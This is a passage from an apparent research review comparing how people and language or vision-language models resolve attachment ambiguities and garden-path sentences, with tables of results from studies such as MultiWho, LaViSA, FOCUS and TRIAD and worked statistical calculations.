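| People | 27% | 64% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 74% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15% | 73% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 58% | 95% |

Lee and colleagues concluded that the models rely rigidly on world knowledge, while people are more flexible. That conclusion fits the last column better than the middle one. When plausibility favored high attachment, the models went against it in 26% to 42% of cases, and Llama followed it less often than people did. When plausibility favored low attachment, so did the default, so the high scores do not come from world knowledge alone.

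A rough calculation separates the two influences. Suppose that the cue decides the answer in a share s of cases and that the default decides the rest:

Rate of following the cue = s + (1 − s) × rate of that attachment without a cue

For people given high-attachment cues, 0.64 = s + (1 − s) × 0.27, so s is about 0.51. With low-attachment cues, s is about 0.57. People therefore seem to use both kinds of cue about equally, and the gap between 64% and 89% comes mostly from their default preference for low attachment. With high-attachment cues, s is 0.50 for Llama and 0.68 for both GPT-4o and Claude. With low-attachment cues, it is 0.71 for Llama, 0.89 for GPT-4o and 1 for Claude. These last three values are imprecise because these cues can change the answer only in the few sentences that a model would otherwise attach high.

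By this measure GPT-4o and Claude relied on plausibility more than people did, but several features of the test could have contributed to the difference:

- **The order of the answers mattered.** GPT-4o followed cues for high attachment 66% of the time when the correct noun came first in the list of answers and 83% when it came second. This difference is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and people.
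- **GPT-4o helped to check the sentences.** In one case it objected that a "schoolfriend" would be too old to be learning to use the potty, and the researchers changed the word to "brother". The cues may therefore fit GPT-4o's associations unusually well.
- **People had to remember the sentence.** They saw the question on a separate screen, whereas the models' prompts contained both the sentence and the question.

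The need to remember the sentence might also explain some of what Lee and colleagues call flexibility. After reading "Mr. Johnson visited the baby of the mother who was in a stroller", many people answered that the mother was in the stroller. They may have been open to an unusual scene, as Lee and colleagues suggest, or they may have read quickly and picked the nearest noun.

People and models often went against the cue in the same sentences. All three models did so in 18 sentences, each read by about 22 people. In 11 of these, between 10 and 18 people gave the same answer as the models. At least one person did so in all but one of the 18. Some of the models' apparent failures may therefore reflect weak cues.

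### Two studies with less favorable results

*Missing the cues* (Scheinberg and colleagues, 2025) tested eight commercial models from the Claude 3, Claude 3.5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o families on similar English sentences. All eight strongly favored low attachment when there was no cue. When low attachment was implausible, the Claude 3.5 models often switched to high attachment, but the GPT models rarely did. The prompt format also affected the answers.

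The result for the GPT models is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's 74% on MultiWho. Both studies used English and tested the GPT-4o family, so neither language nor model age explains the difference. The wording of the prompts and the choice of sentences are more likely causes, given how much the order of the answers mattered in MultiWho.

Karakaş used Turkish sentences in which the relative clause comes before two nouns and can describe either, but one reading is more plausible. For example, one sentence means "The bodyguard of the model who ran away from reporters was very strong". A bodyguard could run away from reporters, but a model is more likely to. Ratings from other people confirmed which reading was more plausible.

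After excluding participants who answered unusually fast or slowly, Karakaş had data from 86 Turkish speakers, who chose between the two nouns. For the models, he compared the average log-probability per token of two continuations, one for each reading. He used 40 sentences for the two smaller models but only 20 for the largest, Qwen3. The table shows how often each chose high attachment:

| | Low attachment more plausible | High attachment more plausible | Shift in points | Approximate 95% range |
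|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 26.3% | 65.2% | +38.9 | |
| Turkish GPT-2 | 30% | 30% | 0 | −28 to +28 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-Turkish | 50% | 60% | +10 | −21 to +41 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 90% | 70% | −20 | −54 to +14 |

The last column shows how uncertain the models' shifts are. It follows from the usual approximation, with n sentences in each condition and p₁ and p₂ as the two rates of high attachment:

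Range = shift ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

None of the models' shifts was significant on Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least this large if plausibility had no effect. But with so few sentences, even a shift as large as people's could easily have been non-significant. With 20 sentences per condition, people's percentages would correspond to about 5 high attachments in one condition and 13 in the other, which gives p ≈ 0.025. With 10 per condition, the number used for Qwen3, a similar shift from 3 to 7 gives p ≈ 0.18. Starting from 3, Qwen3 would have needed 9 high attachments out of 10 for p to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

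Chance makes the problem worse. A model whose true rates exactly matched people's would pass the test about 58% of the time with 20 sentences per condition and 23% with 10, assuming the sentences were independent.

The lack of significance is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores plausibility, but the sizes of the shifts are more informative. People shifted by 38.9 points, which is outside the approximate ranges for Turkish GPT-2 and Qwen3 but just inside the range for the DeepSeek model. So Karakaş has reasonable evidence that Turkish GPT-2 and Qwen3 responded less than people did, but it is unclear whether the DeepSeek model did.

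Qwen3's shift in the wrong direction is harder to interpret. The reversal was significant (p ≈ 0.03) when Karakaş compared the log-probabilities instead of counting which was higher. But the two continuations name different nouns, and the nouns also seem to have differed between the two conditions. Differences in how common the nouns are could therefore produce a reversal in a set of only 20.

Larger sets of sentences now exist. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) uses 10,880 triplets, each with an ambiguous, a high-attachment and a low-attachment version. The triplets rely on cues of age, gender, role or logical contradiction. They are not 10,880 independent tests, because they reuse the same ChatGPT-supplied nouns and clauses in many combinations. They would still make it much easier to detect a shift as large as the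 one people show.

### Why the studies disagree

The Turkish cues were weaker, but not by enough to explain the difference on their own. In English, people chose high attachment 53 percentage points more often when it was the plausible reading than when low attachment was. In Turkish, they chose it 39 points more often. The Turkish cues had about three quarters of the effect of the English ones on people, but hardly any reliable effect on the models.

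Karakaş suggests that Turkish may be difficult because the relative clause comes before the nouns and because tokens often do not match the units of Turkish words. The position of the clause is probably not a serious obstacle for a strong model. Japanese and Korean also put relative clauses before the noun, and on the MultiWho sentences in those languages GPT-4o followed cues for high attachment 78% and 77% of the time, slightly more often than in English. Qwen3 also did fairly well on a broad Turkish benchmark, scoring 73.4 against the best model's 78.6. However, nobody has tested GPT-4o or Claude on Karakaş's sentences, so we cannot tell from his results how much of the difficulty is due to Turkish and how much to the limits of the models.

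The way the researchers measured preferences is another possible cause, since Karakaş used log-probabilities and the English studies used forced choice. But log-probabilities can reveal a shift in attachment, as Pan and Kehler (2025), in *Investigating the use of pragmatic inferences and the predictive power*, found with 60 pairs of beginnings like these:

- Melissa babysits the children of the musician who
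- Melissa detests the children of the musician who

"Detests" makes people expect a reason, probably something about the children. If the relative clause supplies that reason, high attachment becomes more likely. In an earlier experiment, people chose high attachment 36.5% of the time after verbs like "babysits" and 50.6% of the time after verbs like "detests", an odds ratio of about 1.8.

Pan and Kehler compared the probabilities that language models assigned to "are", which agrees with "children", and "is", which agrees with "musician". In four small Llama 3.2 models, verbs like "detests" multiplied the odds of high attachment by 1.5 to 2.1. The models still preferred low attachment after both kinds of verb, so they matched the size of people's shift better than people's choices. GPT-2 showed no reliable shift.

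Size seems to matter, since Turkish GPT-2 and the English GPT-2 did not respond to the cues, while the larger Llama models and the much larger commercial models responded to at least some. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters for each token, which is still more than the 1.2 billion of the smallest Llama model.

More capable models are not always more like people, either. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) compared difficult sentences with easier versions of them. Models of middling ability did worse on the difficult ones, as people do, but the weakest models did badly on both kinds and the strongest did well on both. A very strong model might similarly choose the more plausible reading more consistently than people do.

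The best way to settle the disagreement would be to test the same models on the same sentences with both measures, in Turkish and English. For now, the evidence indicates only that large commercial models from 2024 could use strong cues to overcome the preference for low attachment, and that how often they did depended on the model and the prompt. There is no good evidence yet that any model responds to weaker cues about who usually does what as reliably as people do. All the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not apply to those in use at the end of 2026.

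### Having knowledge and applying it

Karakaş suggests that language models may have world knowledge but apply it unreliably when they have to combine it with sentence structure. This would explain how a model can do well on tests of common sense and badly on attachment. But he did not check whether the three models knew the relevant facts. A small language model may not have learned that fashion models are more likely than bodyguards to run away from reporters, in which case it has no such knowledge to apply. A check could compare the probabilities a language model assigns to two unambiguous sentences, "The model ran away from the reporters" and "The bodyguard ran away from the reporters".

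Pan and Kehler, in *Do Large Language Models Recognize and Utilize Non-Mandated Pragmatic Enrichments?*, included a check of this kind before testing attachment. They tested whether models understood that "Melissa detests the children who are arrogant and rude" gives a reason for the detesting, while "Melissa detests the children who live in La Jolla" does not. GPT-4 and GPT-4o rarely said that a sentence gave a reason when it did not.

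Pan and Kehler added ", and I don't know why" to each sentence for the models whose probabilities were available. This addition is odd when the sentence has already given the reason, and all four Llama 3.2 models gave it a lower probability after "arrogant and rude" than after "live in La Jolla", but GPT-2 did not. The Llama models therefore made the inference and used a related expectation in attachment. GPT-2 did neither, so it may have failed on attachment because it missed the inference.

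GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, is a clearer example of a model that has knowledge but does not apply it. Davis and van Schijndel tested it in *Discourse structure interacts with reference but not syntax in neural language models* (2020). Pan and Kehler report that verbs like "detests" affected how the model interpreted pronouns but not how it attached relative clauses.

Even direct questions can be an unreliable test of a model's world knowledge. While writing the MultiWho sentences, the researchers asked GPT-4o to check the cue in "the neighbor of the boy who was a midwife". In English, it answered that the midwife was more likely to be the neighbor. In Chinese, it rejected the cue because people of any gender can be midwives. That is true, but it overlooks the boy's age, which makes him unlikely to be a midwife.

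### When following a stereotype is an error

A model that follows a cue 100% of the time when people follow it 89% of the time is wrong as a model of human reading, but it may still be right if the aim is to find the meaning the writer intended. Suppose 80% of the people who write a certain kind of sentence intend the more plausible reading. A reader who always chooses that reading is correct 80% of the time. A reader who chooses it only 80% of the time, without knowing which cases are exceptions, is correct in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases, so copying people's percentages would make the model less accurate.

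Nobody knows the real percentage for the MultiWho sentences, because researchers made them up rather than describing actual people. It could be lower than the facts about the world suggest, because a writer has more reason to mention a woman's beard than a man's. Researchers could estimate the percentage from published sentences whose surrounding text makes the intended reading clear.

The answer also depends on how reliable the cue is. Babies don't drive cars, so a model that always attaches "who was driving a car" to the baby's brother will almost never be wrong. Other MultiWho sentences depend on stereotypes about gender roles, such as who takes part in beauty contests. A model that treats these stereotypes as certain will misread every exception as fitting the stereotype. This matters more in translation or in summaries of people's records than in a reading experiment, because the error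 can produce a false statement about a real person.

Following plausibility is clearly an error when the grammar allows only one reading. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami built a test of 9,720 questions around sentences such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed", each with an implausible counterpart that has the same structure. Here the dog did the chasing. Swapping the two animals would make the cat the chaser, however unlikely that may be.

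## Garden-path sentences and plausible misreadings

"While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" has only one grammatical reading. Readers tend to take "the deer" as the object of "hunted" at first, but "ran" needs a subject, and only "the deer" can be that subject. The sentence therefore means that the man was hunting and the deer ran into the woods, and it does not specify what he was hunting. Structure-first and constraint-based theories both predict the initial mistake. Until about 2000, most researchers assumed that readers either corrected it completely or failed to understand the sentence.

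### Believing that the man hunted the deer

Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001), in *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, tested that assumption by asking questions such as "Did Bill hunt the deer?" In one experiment, 36 students read 42 sentences at their own pace. Some versions made the hunt implausible by putting the deer in a zoo. Others added "that was brown and graceful" after "deer", so that readers held the wrong analysis for longer. The table shows how often the students wrongly answered yes:

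| Sentence | Short version | Long version |
|---|---:|---:|
| While Bill hunted the deer ran into the woods | 28.6% | 43.7% |
| While Bill hunted the deer paced in the zoo | 11.1% | 31.4% |
| While Bill hunted the pheasant the deer ran into the woods | 10.7% | 16.3% |

World knowledge clearly influenced the answers, since people seldom hunt in zoos. The students also weren't just guessing. After the long version of the first sentence, they rated their confidence at 3.25 out of 4 when they wrongly answered yes and 3.10 when they correctly answered no.

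Perhaps they never corrected the structure. To check, Christianson and colleagues gave another 24 students sentences like "As Harry chewed the steak that was brown and juicy fell to the floor". The students wrongly answered that Harry chewed the steak in 73% of cases, but denied that the steak fell in only 15%. Most had evidently made "the steak" the subject of "fell" while still believing that Harry had chewed it.

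A reader with a perfect grasp of the structure might also answer yes, because a deer mentioned alongside a hunter is probably his quarry. Christianson and colleagues separated this inference from a misreading with verbs like "dress" and "wash", which describe something people do to themselves when there is no object. In "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", Anna dressed herself. A comma after "dressed" prevents the misreading without changing any words. With 16 students, the rates of wrong "yes" answers were:

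| | Verbs like "dress" | Verbs like "hunt" |
|---|---:|---:|
| Without a comma | 57.3% | 71.9% |
| With a comma | 11.5% | 41.7% |

For verbs like "hunt", inference alone could explain a rate of about 42%, and the garden path added another 30 points. Few students made the inference for verbs like "dress", but the garden path still added 46 points. The misreading is therefore real, but answers to a question about hunting reflect both the misreading and reasonable guesses.

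Christianson and colleagues proposed that readers often settle for an interpretation that is "good enough". At "spit up", the reader needs a subject for the verb and uses "the baby". This solves the immediate problem, so the reader may not discard the earlier idea that Anna dressed the baby, especially if it is plausible. They connected this to other errors, such as answering "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, overlooking that it was Noah.

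*Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations* (Slattery, Sturt and colleagues, 2013) used two eye-tracking experiments to investigate what readers leave unfinished when they misread garden-path sentences, and attributed the misreadings to competition between syntactic structures. Christianson and colleagues had considered a similar explanation but doubted it because they expected competition to make readers less confident.

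### Plausibility in people and models

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, put the same questions to people and language models. They varied plausibility by changing the noun, as in "While the man hunted the child ran into the woods". They also reversed the clauses to remove the garden path, and included verbs like "wash". Each person saw one sentence, word by word, and answered one question. People correctly answered 95% of simple questions, such as "Did the deer run into the woods?", but only 37% of questions about the misreading.

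Plausibility affected people's answers more than structure did. If the published estimates use the usual log-odds scale, an implausible noun multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 8 (e^2.13). With plausible nouns, reversing the clauses multiplied the odds by only about 1.6 (e^0.46), an effect that was not quite significant.

The models first saw a few worked examples without garden paths. The table gives the average probability that three OpenAI models assigned to the answer counted as correct, with one example of each sentence type:

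| Sentence type | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods | 9% | 17% | 68% |
| The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted | 16% | 12% | 44% |
| While the man hunted the child ran into the woods | 62% | 79% | 89% |
| The child ran into the woods while the man hunted | 83% | 83% | 92% |
| While the boy washed the dog barked loudly | 22% | 38% | 92% |
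| The dog barked loudly while the boy washed | 83% | 71% | 99% |

The first four rows have a scoring problem. Amouyal and colleagues counted "no" as correct, although they acknowledge that the accurate answer about the deer is "Not necessarily". GPT-4o and o1-preview did even worse when the sentence had no garden path, so the garden path cannot explain their low scores in the first row. The models may have made the same reasonable guess as people.

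The last two rows test structure better, because "no" really is the right answer there. GPT-4 lost about 60 points on the garden-path version, while o1-preview, the most accurate model in the study, lost only 7. Its remaining errors were mostly on sentences where "yes" was a plausible guess.

Amouyal and colleagues also asked models to split each sentence in two, for example into "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Nearly all the models were right more than 90% of the time when the clauses were reversed, and all did worse on garden-path sentences. This task avoids the ambiguous "no", but a model can easily split the reversed sentences by copying the words on either side of "while".

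### GPT-5 on seven kinds of difficult sentence

In October 2025, the same researchers extended the comparison to 31 models and seven structures in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*. People averaged 25.8% on the four kinds of garden-path sentence and 32.4% on the other three structures. GPT-5 averaged 46.8% on the garden paths and 93.7% on the others. In the table, the first four sentences are garden paths, and the "easy version" is a rewording without the difficulty. The last column is GPT-5's score at low effort plus the reported gain from more reasoning.

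| Sentence | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, low effort, easy version | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods | 13% | 32% | 27% | 87% |
| The complex houses married soldiers | 19% | 45% | 80% | 81% |
| The policeman saw the lights were off | 30% | 45% | 53% | 92% |
| The chef hired last month worked overtime | 42% | 65% | 98% | 94% |
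| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored | 28% | 83% | 94% | 82% |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat | 32% | 98% | 95% | 98% |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain | 37% | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The 46.8% is therefore GPT-5's result at low effort. At high effort, the model averages about 88% on garden paths, although the researchers ran that condition only once per question instead of eight times.

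Even at low effort, the garden path doesn't explain every error. GPT-5 did slightly worse on "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted" than on the garden-path version. The expected answer to "Did the policeman see the lights?", which is "no", is also debatable. The sentences about the complex and the chef give better evidence of a garden-path effect, because removing the ambiguity raised GPT-5's score by 35 and 33 points.

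The human figures are also hard to interpret, because any answer that took longer than five seconds counted as an error and people could not reread the sentence, while the models had all of it in the prompt. On sentences like the one about the deer, people were right only 13% of the time, whereas Christianson's students were right 71% of the time on the short, plausible version. Those students had no such deadline, could read at their own pace and answered many questions.

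The head-injury sentence shows that plausibility can mislead people even without a garden path. Literally, it means that one may ignore any head injury, however trivial. Most people take it to mean that no head injury should be ignored, which is much more sensible. GPT-5 gave the literal answer far more often than people did, so it was less likely to replace an odd meaning with a sensible one.

### What a garden path leaves behind

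A misreading can also affect the text that follows. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, studied this in 24 open models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters. After a garden-path sentence, Ding measured how strongly each model preferred to treat "the baby" as the object in a new sentence:

Preference = log P("While the nurse washed the baby") − log P("While the nurse washed, the baby")

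The missing comma in the first sentence could make the model more likely to omit one, so Ding subtracted the effects of punctuation and of the verb. Averaged across 22 models, the garden path still raised the preference by 0.72, roughly doubling the odds of an object (e^0.72 ≈ 2.05). This was 76% of the effect of a sentence in which the man actually hunts the deer.

The cause seems to be that these networks compute an internal representation of "the deer" before they process "ran" and do not revise it afterwards. In nine models, Ding replaced that representation with the one from a version of the sentence with a comma, where the deer is already the subject, and only 37% of the effect remained. Replacing the representations of "ran into the woods" left the effect intact.

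The models also answered "yes" to "Did the man hunt the deer?" more often after the garden path than after the version with a comma. But the sentences that produced more of these answers did not have a stronger effect on later text, so one kind of lingering misreading doesn't predict the other.

### Why the predicted slowdown is too small

According to surprisal theory, the time a word takes to read rises in proportion to its surprisal. Language models usually assign higher surprisal to the word that reveals a garden path, so they predict where people slow down, but they are much worse at predicting by how much. *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen, 2022) measured the unexpectedness of the grammatical structure separately from that of the word and found the same problem.

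GPT-2's surprisal predicts much less slowdown than readers show on sentences like "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", in which someone fed the lamb to the girl. People take over 300 milliseconds longer to read "remained" and the next two words than when the sentence includes "who was" before "fed". GPT-2's surprisal for those words is about 4 bits higher without "who was". In ordinary sentences, each bit of surprisal adds about 2 milliseconds of reading time, so the predicted slowdown is about 8 milliseconds.

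Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested whether models avoid surprise by keeping more structures in play than people can. They used networks that predict both words and sentence structure, so they could limit the number of structures directly. Such a network calculates the probability of the next word by averaging over the structures it has kept:

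P(next word) = sum over structures of P(structure | words so far) × P(next word | structure, words so far)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the wrong structure has a probability of 0.95 and the right one 0.05, and that "remained" has a probability of 0.0001 under the wrong structure and 0.1 under the right one. The surprisal of "remained" is about 7.6 bits if the network keeps both structures and 13.3 bits if it has dropped the right one. At 2 milliseconds per bit, this difference of about 5.7 bits adds only about 11 milliseconds to the predicted reading time.

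Timkey and colleagues trained 20 networks and allowed each to keep between 1 and 1,000 structures. The predicted slowdown was generally largest with about 2 to 10 structures. With only one, the network often analyzed even the unambiguous sentence poorly, so the difference between the two versions shrank. But no limit brought the prediction close to the human slowdown, even when the researchers removed every structure compatible with the correct reading. The networks still gave "remained" too high a probability under a structure that made it ungrammatical. Fewer structures also made the networks worse at predicting reading times for ordinary sentences. The researchers concluded that a full explanation probably needs another process besides surprisal, such as reanalysis.

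In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) showed that surprisal can predict much larger slowdowns if a model's probabilities change. They trained GPT-2 further on people's reading times for garden-path sentences, then tested it on new sentences with different ambiguous verbs. For sentences like the one about the deer, the smallest version of GPT-2 predicted about 15% of the human slowdown at the word after the disambiguating one before this training, and 73% afterward. It also became better at predicting reading times for ordinary text, but worse at predicting the text itself.

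The training did not reproduce every kind of difficulty. People read "attacked" more slowly in "The reporter that the senator attacked" than in "The reporter that attacked the senator", and researchers usually attribute this difference to memory rather than surprise. The best model captured only 22% of it after similar training.

This result weakens the argument that surprisal cannot account for garden paths, but it doesn't show that surprisal causes the slowdown, because the model learned from the same kind of slowdown it was meant to explain. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that if researchers may adjust a model's probabilities to fit reading times, it is hard to say what result would count against surprisal theory. One remedy they suggest is to restrict the training, for example to about as much text as a person encounters.

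## Sentences that background knowledge cannot settle

One of the photo captions that Blackmore and Stone collected is "brown and white dog with brown and black dog on gray sheet". Either dog could be the one on the sheet. Background knowledge doesn't help here, because dogs of any color lie on sheets, whereas knowing that watches have dials helps with "She repaired the watch with the small dial". A reader would need to see the photograph, as Blackmore and Stone did for 19 of their captions.

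The photograph supplies situational knowledge of this scene, which, unlike world knowledge, may not apply on another occasion. The same caption could accompany another photograph in which the other dog is on the sheet. A reader who sees only the caption has the same information in both cases and no basis for changing the answer. World knowledge cannot supply the missing information, whether a person collects it by hand or a model learns it from text.

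A good reader without the photograph can at least notice the ambiguity. It is often possible to keep both readings open. For example, a translator can turn "I saw the man with the telescope" into a French sentence that is ambiguous in the same way. When a choice is unavoidable, the reader can ask. If p is the probability of the likelier reading, asking is worthwhile when:

(1 − p) × cost of a misunderstanding > cost of asking

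If a misunderstanding is ten times as bad as asking a question, the reader should ask whenever p is below 0.9. World knowledge raises p well above 0.9 for the sentence about the small dial but leaves it near 0.5 for the one about the dogs.

### The apple on the towel

People use the scene in front of them very quickly to interpret speech. Tanenhaus, Spivey-Knowlton and colleagues (1995), in *Integration of Visual and Linguistic Information in Spoken Language Comprehension*, used a head-mounted tracker to record listeners' eye movements as they followed spoken instructions to move real objects, such as "Put the apple on the towel in the box". Until "in the box", the towel sounds like the place to put the apple. Those last words show that "on the towel" describes where the apple is now.

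In one arrangement, the table held an apple on a towel, an empty towel, and a box. Listeners looked at the empty towel on 55% of trials soon after hearing "on the towel", apparently taking it as the destination. They never looked there when the instruction was "Put the apple that's on the towel in the box". The other arrangement included a second apple, on a napkin, and listeners rarely looked at the empty towel with either instruction. The second apple made it useful to say which apple was meant, just as the second safe in Altmann and Steedman's story made it useful to say which safe was meant, but listeners could see the second apple without anyone mentioning it.

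General facts about apples and towels were the same in both arrangements, so they cannot explain the difference. Tanenhaus and colleagues concluded that visual context affects syntactic processing from its earliest moments. Eberhard, Spivey-Knowlton and colleagues (1995), who reviewed this experiment and four others, wrote that the scene eliminated "even strong syntactic preferences". The preference is strong here because "put" needs a destination. Listeners who are still choosing between two apples have less time to glance at a towel, though, so the absence of glances doesn't prove that they never considered it as the destination.

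### One sentence, two pictures

Vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text, can get situational knowledge in a similar way. Researchers test whether they use it by pairing one ambiguous sentence with two pictures that each fit a different reading. A model that always chooses the same reading cannot be right about both, as with the matched pairs of Winograd schemas.

In *LaViSA*, Lee, Inadumi and Yoshino (2026) built a test of this kind from 700 ambiguous sentences, 100 for each of seven types of ambiguity. They started from an older collection with sentences such as "The woman approached the chair with a bag", then used GPT-4o mini to write more and the image generator DALL-E 3 to draw each reading. The model being tested receives the sentence, one picture and two or three unambiguous rewordings, and has to pick the rewording that fits the picture.

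These are the results for the 100 sentences with ambiguous prepositional phrases. The last column is calculated from the other two. When there are two pictures and two possible answers, a model that is right about exactly one picture must have given the same answer to both:

Same answer to both = 2 × (share of pictures right − share of sentences with both right)

| Model | Pictures right | Both pictures right | Same answer to both |
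|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.0% | 89% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 88% | 12% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 93.5% | 88% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.0% | 70% | 30% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.5% | 23% | 75% |

The smallest Gemma model mostly chose the same reading whatever the picture showed, while the three strongest models nearly always changed their answer when the picture changed. Those three may have been close to the highest score the pictures allow. Two people who saw only the pictures and the rewordings matched 92.5% of the prepositional-phrase pictures to the intended reading, so some pictures were probably unclear.

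That check also reveals a weakness of the test. The two people never saw the ambiguous sentence and didn't need it, because the rewordings already spelled out its readings. A model can succeed the same way, by matching pictures to descriptions without recognizing that the original sentence has two structures.

Models did worse on other types. GPT-5.2 was right about both pictures for only 37% of sentences with ellipsis, such as "The lion eats the chicken. Also the cat", where the cat may be eating or being eaten. It was right about all the pictures for 31% of sentences like "The girl holds the laptop or the pen and the book". Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67% and 60%, respectively. The explanations that Qwen3-VL-32B produced in its reasoning mode suggest that some of these errors come from misreading the picture rather than from preferring the usual event. In one case it counted a pen tucked into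 a girl's clothes as something she was holding. In another, it decided that a lion was chasing a cat because the cat was a step ahead, when both were chasing a chicken.

Models look weaker on two other benchmarks. In *MMA*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) paired each text with two different pictures and asked 25 models the same question with each picture. The models answered both versions correctly 53.22% of the time, compared with 88.97% for people. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, reached 78.9%. Models did best on words with several meanings and worst on syntactic ambiguity.

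*MUCAR* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tests 19 models on 1,278 questions in Chinese, English and Malay. One example is "My wife and I met a couple on the boat", in which "on the boat" may say where the meeting took place or which couple it was. A picture taken from a riverbank suggests that only the couple were on the boat, while a picture of a cruise deck suggests that everyone was. In the category for grammatical ambiguity, GPT-4o answered 65% of the questions correctly, but it got every question right in only 41% of the sets. Adding confusing answer options lowered the second figure to 32%. The category also covers ambiguities other than attachment, such as a Chinese sentence in which one word can be either a noun or a verb.

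These results do not necessarily conflict with LaViSA's. The models in MUCAR and the best model in MMA are older than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The LaViSA sentences may also be easier, since even the small Qwen3-VL-4B got 88.5% of the prepositional-phrase pictures right. Nobody has run the same models on all three tests, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from better models.

### The picture or the usual case

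A high score with pictures doesn't show what a model would have answered without them. *FOCUS* (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested models with and without the pictures, using 2,000 pairs of sentences and pictures. It also separated sentences that only the scene can settle, such as "The boy left the girl with tears", from sentences that common sense can settle, such as "The boy answered the question with confidence", since questions don't have confidence.

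For each sentence, the model answered one question about each reading with "yes", "no" or "unsure". Given a blank picture, an ideal model would be unsure about the tears and sure about the confidence. GPT-4o mini did this only in part:

| Answers with a blank picture | Only the scene can settle it | Common sense can settle it |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Unsure" to both questions | 41.2% | 22.2% |
| Contradictory answers | 36.0% | 28.4% |
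| Chose one reading | 22.9% | 49.4% |

When the model chose a reading in the right-hand column, it almost always chose the sensible one (49.1% against 0.3%). It thus had some relevant world knowledge and some ability to detect when that knowledge was not enough. The other five models, all open, answered "unsure" much less often, and three never did so consistently.

With the right picture, GPT-4o mini answered both questions correctly for 55.6% of the sentences that needed the scene and 59.1% of the others. The picture therefore helped most with the sentences that common sense could not settle. Across all six models, at least 88% of the failures were contradictory answers, such as "yes" to both readings, so the models seldom committed to the wrong reading.

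The wording of a sentence can still override the picture. For "The boy looked at the girl drinking the milk", with a picture of the boy drinking, most of the models answered that the girl was drinking. They answered correctly when they saw the picture without the sentence. On sentences that needed the picture to resolve the ambiguity, five of the six models were more accurate without the sentence than with it. CogVLM's accuracy, for example, rose from 59.7% to 68.5% when the sentence was removed. Boys drink milk as often as girls do, so the error seems to come from a tendency to attach "drinking" to the nearest noun, not from knowledge of what usually happens.

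Models clearly use pictures on ordinary questions. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on questions about 540 images. On the original, easier questions, the models scored 40–69% with the images and 5–9% without them. But a model may rely on a picture when the text offers few clues and neglect it when the text strongly suggests an answer. Unlike questions that nobody can answer without the image, the sentence about the milk tests what a model does when the picture and the text's suggestion conflict.

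*TRIAD* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds sound, so each of its 327 items combines a text, a picture and a recording. Five annotators checked that any two of the three leave more than one possible answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90.4% of the items right. It got every item right in 71.2% of the groups of related scenes, compared with 91.6% for people, who answered a sample of 100 items.

When the researchers gave Gemini only the text, it still got 85.7% of the items right, while people got 41.8%. Kang and colleagues conclude that models take shortcuts through the text and the answer options. But in groups where only the picture or the recording changes, the text should give no hint of which answer is right. Gemini's score therefore suggests that differences in the wording of questions or options gave many answers away, despite the annotators' checks.

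Removing the answer options made an even larger difference. Gemini's score fell from 90.4% to 18.4%, while people's fell only from 95.1% to 88.4%. Two other models graded these free answers, so the exact figures depend partly on the graders. TRIAD also mixes syntactic ambiguity with 17 other kinds. Still, a drop this large is a reason not to treat the 94% on LaViSA as the rate at which models would work out an attachment on their own.

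### Noticing that a sentence is ambiguous

Without a picture, a model can do no more than the reader of the dog caption can, and the first step is to notice the ambiguity. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test of this, AmbiEnt, with 1,645 examples annotated by linguists. The paper defines ambiguity by its effect on entailment, or what follows from a sentence. By this definition, "I saw the man with the telescope" is ambiguous because "The man had a telescope" follows from it under noun attachment but not under verb attachment. The models had to recognize such ambiguities and spell out the readings. Human judges accepted only 32% of the readings that GPT-4 wrote, compared with 90% of those in the dataset.

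In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) asked models directly whether a sentence was ambiguous. They took eight structurally ambiguous sentences and replaced words to make 1,097 versions. "The man saw the woman with the binoculars" stays ambiguous, because people see with binoculars. "The man saw the woman with the book" counts as unambiguous, because nobody sees with a book. To answer correctly, a model needs the same world knowledge it would use to choose a reading, because it has to judge whether that knowledge settles which reading is right.

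Four open models of about 7 billion parameters answered eight differently worded prompts. Their average accuracy on the structural sentences was:

- **Gemma:** 52.5%
- **Llama 3:** 46.2%
- **Qwen 2.5:** 43.6%
- **Mistral:** 36.0%

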